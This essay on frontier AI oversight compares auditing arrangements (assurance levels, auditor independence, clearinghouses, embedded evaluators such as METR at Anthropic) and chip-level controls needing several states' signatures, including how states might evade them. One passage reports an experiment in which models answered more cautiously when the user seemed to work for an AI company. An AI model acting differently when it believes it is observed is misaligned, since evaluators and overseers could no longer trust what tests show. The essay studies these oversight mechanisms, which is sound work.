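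Brundage and colleagues report that, at the end of 2025, companies could take all four steps. Developers took part voluntarily and negotiated confidential contracts one at a time. Philanthropy and the developers funded the evaluators. Most evaluators could only query a model, as ordinary customers do, and rarely had more than a few weeks to test it. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessors without naming them. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs its goodwill to get access to the next model.

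Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known non-profits, had roughly 21–50 and 15–20 staff respectively. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. A small field does at least make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

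In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can still look for another auditor.

### What each assurance level lets an auditor conclude

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. A favourable finding about a public chatbot may be true but misleading if staff use a less restricted version of the same model internally. Auditors would therefore look at all the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

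The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much an auditor could have missed.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries to the model and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Anything the company deliberately hides |
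| AAL-2 | Months, with a partial view inside the model, internal records and staff interviews | The company's own tests are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties |
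| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

By very rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

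An auditor may investigate thoroughly but be afraid to report what it finds, so the independence rules become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, people moving between an auditor and a developer must wait before working on an audit, and the auditor must have several sources of income. Payment must come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, so the company may still pay for the audits that are feasible now.

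At every level, a company could try to hide a problem by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

They also propose an accreditation programme that would certify auditors' basic skills and specialities such as biosecurity. The "auditor of auditors" could fine auditors and have a second firm repeat an audit with the same access. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. But the US board on which they model this body shows the limits of such oversight, because its inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for carelessness and box-ticking.

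### Five ways to arrange an audit

The main arrangements differ in how much power they give the company over its auditor. Some are still proposals, and the table shows how those would probably work.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the auditor's role | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-chosen auditor | The company | The company or philanthropists | The company | Depends on the contract |
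| State-licensed private auditor | The company, from a state list | The company | The company or the state | Depends on state law |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | AI companies, through a common fee | The clearinghouse | Depends on the final rules |
| Government tester | The government | Taxpayers | The government | The government and the company, with limited publication |
| Evaluator inside the company | The company, at Anthropic | Varies by evaluator | The company, unless a law requires access | The evaluator, and the public after redactions |

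### Auditors chosen from a list

Auditors who depend on clients for work may compete to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recount that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it objected to Enron's accounts, and it could end up auditing work it had helped design.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the US advocacy group Transparency Coalition, defends private auditing by arguing that the scandal destroyed Andersen, which gives other firms good reason to protect their reputations. But a firm's reputation suffers only if someone discovers the fraud, and that risk did not stop Andersen from signing.

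A cap on how much an auditor earns from one client would help, but is hard to apply to frontier AI. In other industries, warning thresholds are often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If an auditor worked only for five frontier developers and earned the same from each, every client would account for 20% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

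Licensing adds a state that can exclude bad auditors. Three US states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's summary of 28 October:

- Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year. It sets rules for access, keeping records and publishing the results.
- California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Its companion, SB 813, asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will write standards for auditors.
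- Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors. Legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Of these, only the Illinois law requires developers to be audited, and only the California register bars unregistered firms from doing the audits. None of the three, as the Coalition describes them, stops developers from choosing their own auditor, so a developer could still pick the most lenient one on the list.

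The state could answer this objection by inspecting auditors and revoking the licences of those that miss obvious faults. It would then need inspectors who understand frontier models, and it would compete for them with the companies and audit firms it oversees. If most of the licensing agency's staff came from those firms and hoped to return, the agency could itself be captured.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

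The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar problem with pollution audits. It required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly left about half of the plants under the old system. For the others they made four changes:

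1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent technicians measured some of the emissions again to check the auditors' figures.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, which suggests that managers had been relying on lenient reports.

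This is strong evidence that better incentives can make auditors more honest, partly because many of the auditors worked under both systems. But all four changes took effect together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying auditors differently. The threat of a second measurement may have mattered just as much.

An AI auditor's work would be harder to recheck. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

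### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system similar to Gujarat's for the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, and a common industry fee would pay for the work. Developers could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract or replace a strict one.

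The plan's weak point is its opt-in fee. If a few large developers paid most of it, they could threaten to leave when the clearinghouse assigned an auditor they disliked. Congress could remove that threat by making the fee compulsory. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits.

Even with a compulsory fee, one body would still make every appointment, and whoever captured it would influence every audit. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. It therefore proposes that private firms do the technical work under federal oversight. This would keep political appointees out of the testing, but they might still choose the testers. Assigning auditors at random from a list would help, because officials could then decide who joined the list but not who audited a particular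 company.

Insurers could pay the auditors instead. An insurer that covers the damage from a model loses money if an auditor understates the risk, so it wants an accurate report. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and they would have little reason to pay for audits of risks they don't cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one way of paying auditors because there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026.

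### Government testers

Government testers don't need developers' fees. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues.

An inspector may find a problem without having the power to act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, it would delay a dangerous model only until the deadline passed. A developer could therefore get around the evaluation by persuading Congress to keep CAISI's budget small, without having to influence its findings.

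A larger budget and the power to block a release would answer this objection. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for mandatory testing and, in the words of Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), government power to stop dangerous systems.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts to do most of the auditing, and they don't want one institution to hold so much power over AI. They note that regulators without enough technical staff tend to let manufacturers certify too much of their own work, a danger shown by the Boeing 737 MAX disasters. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that, with only about five frontier developers to audit, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry starting from scratch.

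### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. The other four were risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development.

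Anthropic began without being legally required to. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

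Critics expect the six to start seeing things as their hosts do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it harder to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which six people could hardly provide.

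Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Unlike a bank supervisor, which has legal authority, METR can lose its access whenever Anthropic chooses to withdraw it.

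METR's first results after the announcement give the critics only partial support. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But it also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a doubt that a captured evaluator would probably not have disclosed.

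The public could check much less of the evidence than METR could. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. Krywko reports that Amodei has promised Anthropic will not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. But outsiders who can't see the redacted text have to take METR's word that Anthropic kept this promise.

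A model may also behave differently when evaluators work inside the company. Krywko describes an August experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but evaluators with employee-like accounts should also test the model as ordinary users.

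A law could answer Gyges's strongest objection by taking away the company's power to end access. But if the company still chose the evaluator, it could pick a sympathetic one. Combining embedded evaluators with a clearinghouse would avoid this, because the clearinghouse could choose the team, pay it and rotate its members before they became too close to the company's staff.

### Several signatures, one client

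None of these arrangements requires k of n auditors to sign a finding. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks developers to engage "at least one" qualified independent evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want several auditors at AAL-3, but a lead auditor coordinates their work. AAL-4 comes closest to a signing committee, because several independently chosen teams would each verify the company's claims, but Brundage and colleagues don't set how many teams must agree.

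A joint signature would help most against honest mistakes. In the earlier example, each auditor has a 20% chance of overlooking a fault. If a regulator names five such auditors and requires three signatures, an undeserved pass requires at least three of them to overlook the fault. The chance of that is 5.8% if their mistakes are independent.

Now suppose the company pays all five, and there is a 30% chance that fear of losing its business makes them all sign regardless of what they found. The table shows how often a faulty model would pass.

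| Rule | No pressure from the client | 30% chance of pressure that sways everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 20% | 44% |
| Three of five auditors | 5.8% | 34% |

The extra four auditors reduce the figure from 44% to 34%. Using a single auditor free of that pressure reduces it to 20%, at roughly a fifth of the cost. The 30% chance of pressure is only an illustration. If it were below about 15%, three signatures would protect better than one auditor not paid by its client. A regulator that can afford both should first change who pays, because the benefit of each additional signature depends on who pays.

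Signatures can also make individual auditors more careful. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

Brundage and colleagues assume for AAL-3 that at least one auditor is honest and competent, but one may not be enough. Under a three-of-five rule, the other four could sign without that auditor. Giving every auditor the right to publish its reasons for not signing would protect against this without the deadlocks of a five-of-five rule.

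## AI chip rules that need several states' signatures

An auditor's published objection helps only if someone acts on it. An AI chip could instead enforce a signature requirement directly, by running only under rules that enough governments have signed. Each of those governments would then have some control over computers in its rivals' territory.

Petrie and colleagues propose AI chips whose rules need several states' signatures, a design they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A state that limits its own AI development wants proof that its rivals are doing the same, but inspectors who checked this thoroughly would also learn how the rivals build their models. A neutral inspector could avoid this by reporting only whether each side complied. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could agree on one, so their design uses a device on each chip to check compliance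 instead.

### A processor that guards the chip

Every AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the device's secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs and attaches a signed count to any result it sends to another chip. The count has to list each chip's work separately, because a single running total would count some work twice. For example, if one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the correct total is 3,000, but adding the returned total to the first chip's own 2,000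 would give 5,000. A state can use the full list to prove that its model stayed under the limit without revealing the exact total.

In a verification-based agreement, the states would stop there and punish violations by other means. In a rule-based agreement, the guarantee processor would also block any training run that exceeded the limit, so the states would need a way to change the rules on chips already in use.

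New rules would arrive as firmware, the low-level software that runs the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a k-of-n check, in which the processor installs new firmware only if at least k of the n listed members have signed it. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, and adjusting a number within an agreed range a smaller majority. Updates can arrive by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

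The signatures offer no protection if the processor's manufacturer has built in a way around them. Remote attestation has the same weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

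### Signing, expiry and extension

For a rule-based agreement, Aarne and Petrie outline a basic arrangement run by a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. Each guarantee processor leaves the factory with the approvers' public keys. A new rule set needs every approver's signature. Each rule set expires after a fixed time, for example three months, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed another by then. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones.

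Requiring every approver to sign stops some of them from passing rules against the others. If two approvers wanted to slow down a type of chip used mainly by a third, the third could refuse to sign. But this also means no restriction passes until the approver least worried about the risk accepts it. Adding approvers protects better against abuse, but it slows agreement and tends to make the rules more permissive.

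Expiry stops chip owners from ignoring new rules. If the states instead asked owners to prove which version they run and punished those who fell behind, a state could delay its own update until everyone else had installed theirs. It would then be the only one able to break the new rules. With expiry, it can do this only until the old rules run out. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month at first, so that the approvers can fix bugs quickly, and longer ones once the firmware is stable.

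Without extension, expiry would lock every chip if negotiations failed, and any approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. The danger is greatest if one approver has secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules, because it could then shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

### Three blocs and one deadline

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, must all sign any new rules, so each can veto them, and the current rules expire on 31 March. The table shows how the number of signatures needed to extend the current rules changes what the blocs can do.

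| Signatures needed to extend | Who can prevent an extension | Who can secretly extend old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any bloc |
| Two | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| Three | Any bloc | Nobody, since all three must sign |

If an extension needs two signatures, A and B can agree to withhold theirs. They might tell C that its chips will lock on 1 April unless it shares its best AI models. The threat is less credible if A's and B's own chips would lock too. But A and B could sign an extension and install it only in their own data centres. C's chips would then lock unless C obtained a copy. The copy would work on C's chips if the extension didn't name particular devices.

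If an extension needs only one signature, no two blocs can coerce the third this way. But suppose all three blocs sign stricter rules in March. B could also secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. This is the same problem as conflicting signatures on a log, and here the number of dishonest blocs needed equals the number of signatures an extension requires.

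Requiring three of five signatures instead of two of three would make both a lockout and a secret extension harder, as it does for any committee, but all five approvers would then have to agree on every new rule set.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions. The first is for chips to use remote attestation to prove which rules they are running, and to block any return to an older version. But B could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. The second is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting rule sets. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

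Some people might want a group of approvers to have this power because two blocs worried about safety could withhold an extension until a reckless third bloc accepted stricter limits. Blocs that wanted the third's technology could use the same threat just as effectively.

### Other ways to decide

States could vote on new rules instead of requiring every approver's signature. Large states could have several votes, and even a multinational company might bargain for one. A state that could not block a rule alone would worry that the others might combine against it, for example by voting to make it share its technology, so major states would probably insist on enough votes for a veto.

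Suppose there are ten votes and a rule needs seven to pass, so four votes can block it. If two major states hold four votes each and two small states hold one each, the small states' votes never matter. The major states can pass any rule together with their eight votes, and if either one refuses, the remaining six votes are too few. The supermajority requirement therefore works as a committee of two approvers. A more even distribution of votes would let most states restrain a dominant one. A major state might accept that if it didn't know whether it would end up as the dominant one.

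Expired chips could fall back on a restrictive baseline instead of locking. The baseline might allow any computation on a small cluster of chips, and specific models that authorities have permanently approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. A missed deadline would then do less harm, so the states might not need extensions. They might also more readily accept being outvoted, although major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research.

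A baseline is hard to get right because nobody can force owners to update it. Any security flaw in it stays, and so does the approval of a model later found to have a dangerous use. A generous baseline leaves the rules with little to control, while a very strict one is almost the same as a lockout.

The firmware could also limit what future rules may contain. A ban on rules that single out one state would make majority voting safer for states in the minority, but a processor could enforce it only with a precise technical definition of "single out". The original flexHEG idea relied on such limits to stop governments from later adding surveillance. Petrie and colleagues think these limits are probably infeasible in early versions.

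A simpler limit is a ratchet, under which rules can only be loosened, so nobody has to fear harsher ones later. After a serious accident, states might ban all large computations on new chips, then permit them type by type as they learned which were safe. But the states couldn't tighten the rules in response to a new danger, and better algorithms might eventually make computations below the original size threshold dangerous.

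Finally, states could welcome the veto. If AI development puts everyone at risk, there is a case for letting it continue only while every major power consents. Aarne and Petrie think this would work best if chips for research and chips for running finished models had different rules. A dispute could then halt frontier research while the hospital's agent kept running under a baseline that allowed no research.

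### Should a few states hold this power?

Shared rules bind states for longer than a promise does, because no state can rewrite them alone. Aarne and Petrie think this could help prevent a war. A state that is strong militarily but falling behind in AI might be tempted to use force while it still can. A lasting say over how other states use AI would give it a reason to wait.

The same rigidity is dangerous if the rules stop binding one side. Suppose C discovers a flaw that frees all its chips from the limits. A and B find out and want to lift their own limits to keep up, but new rules need C's signature, and C refuses. Letting A and B lift the limits without C would solve this, but they could then abandon the agreement whenever they liked. Aarne and Petrie warn that this possibility alone might keep major states from joining.

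They use a simple model of when a state would cheat. Two rivals each value keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If one side cheats, a race follows, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The cheater's expected value is 1.5 × 0.9 × p, where p is its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If p is below 74%, that value is less than 1, so a state does better by keeping the agreement. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

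In a verification-based agreement, the other side can drop its own restraints as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps p close to 50%. In a rule-based agreement, it first has to remove the restrictions on its chips, so p is higher. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification is probably more stable, provided it addresses the dangers that led to the agreement. But verification leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse could start a very fast race. The model makes agreements look more stable than they are because it treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. A state that considers defeat less bad than catastrophe has more reason to gamble.

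States whose signatures aren't required have the most reason to object. Their chips would lock if the signing states quarrelled, and they couldn't veto rules that hurt them. A state that makes its own AI chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without a guarantee processor, but most states have to buy theirs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects many states to reject any power to disable chips remotely if only a few parties hold it.

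Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. Forty of them might share a key that any 21 could use to sign, and the chip would receive one ordinary signature. Any 20 could then block the group's signature, so a major power with influence over 20 small states would in effect gain a second veto. A small state outvoted within the group would be no better off than before.

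Operating licences could protect small states better if each chip needed a regularly renewed licence that any one of several major states could issue. Disabling a country's chips would then require all of those states to refuse. The drawback is that one careless or friendly state could license chips that all the others wanted to stop, a weakness also found in certificate authority systems.

Petrie and colleagues defend shared control by arguing that governments convinced of AI's danger will control chips anyway. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Rules that several rivals must sign would be less one-sided than one government's rules. But a state could sign shared rules and keep its export controls, and countries without a signature would then face both. A verification-based agreement avoids much of this problem because it gives no government a new way to switch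 off another's chips.

### Other proposals and hidden chips

Other researchers have proposed requiring signatures on individual training runs. In a scheme by Sastry and colleagues, a run would start only after all the required parties signed it. Belfield has made a similar proposal. Ansari compares these ideas to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Approving each run gives states closer control than approving general rules, but it gives every signer many more chances to delay a rival. Ansari lists unanswered questions about who would choose the signers, how they would manage their keys and what would happen if a signer did not respond.

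*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before certain training runs, four include a way to disable chips remotely, and three include licences that chips must renew. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, so it doesn't address how many states should control the approvals.

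These signatures can't restrain chips that the other states don't know about, so a state could sign and follow every new rule set at its known data centres while breaking the rules elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites.

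### What exists and what is planned

Several parts of a flexHEG already exist, but in April 2026 Ansari rated the full design as technically plausible with no working prototype. Ansari gave the lowest of four ratings, "speculative", to signatures from several parties on a training run.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Chips that run only firmware signed by their manufacturer | In use |
| Remote attestation by a single AI chip | In use |
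| Estimating a chip's location from how quickly it answers distant servers | Early prototype |
| Testing a model without revealing the model or the test questions | Prototype on existing hardware |
| Guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Research and development |
| Several states' signatures on a training run | Concept, with no prototype |
| Approvers, expiring rules and extensions | Design on paper |

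The funding has been modest. In late 2024 three funders expected to give $4.1 million for flexHEG research, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The largest recommended grants were $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil and $1.23 million for Amodo Design, with smaller grants for TamperSec and several universities. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered a further $2 million to $10 million for research on chip verification, including for an organisation that would build flexHEGs. A working version is estimated to cost $10 million to $100 million, so the most Longview offered would only match the low end of that estimate.

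The roadmap behind that estimate divides the work into four projects. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates 2 to 10 person-years for an enclosure that reveals tampering and 10 to 40 for designing a guarantee processor. Recording what the chips compute would take about 24 person-years, and checking those records against the rules would take at least four more. All four projects concern the device, so states would still have to agree politically on how to choose the approvers and settle a deadlock.

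Governments would also have the chips in their own buildings. Longview Philanthropy thinks hardware probably can't stop a state willing to tamper openly, but could deter one afraid of getting caught. This favours verification over binding rules, since a verification-based agreement only needs tampering to be visible.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in July, suggests demand for tools of this kind. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026) reported in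 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total had passed 1,200 by 29 July. In September Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

The employees' request implies some form of verification, but they did not endorse flexHEGs or any other chip mechanism. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that companies and countries would need to confirm that the others were keeping to an agreement. Inspectors, power meters or reports from cloud companies might meet that need sooner than chip mechanisms. The letter is evidence of demand from AI developers, but a rule-based agreement would depend on governments giving up some control over their own chips.

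Time may be the larger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Adding the processor to existing chips, for example by replacing their network cards, would be faster, but an attacker could more easily separate the processor from the chip.
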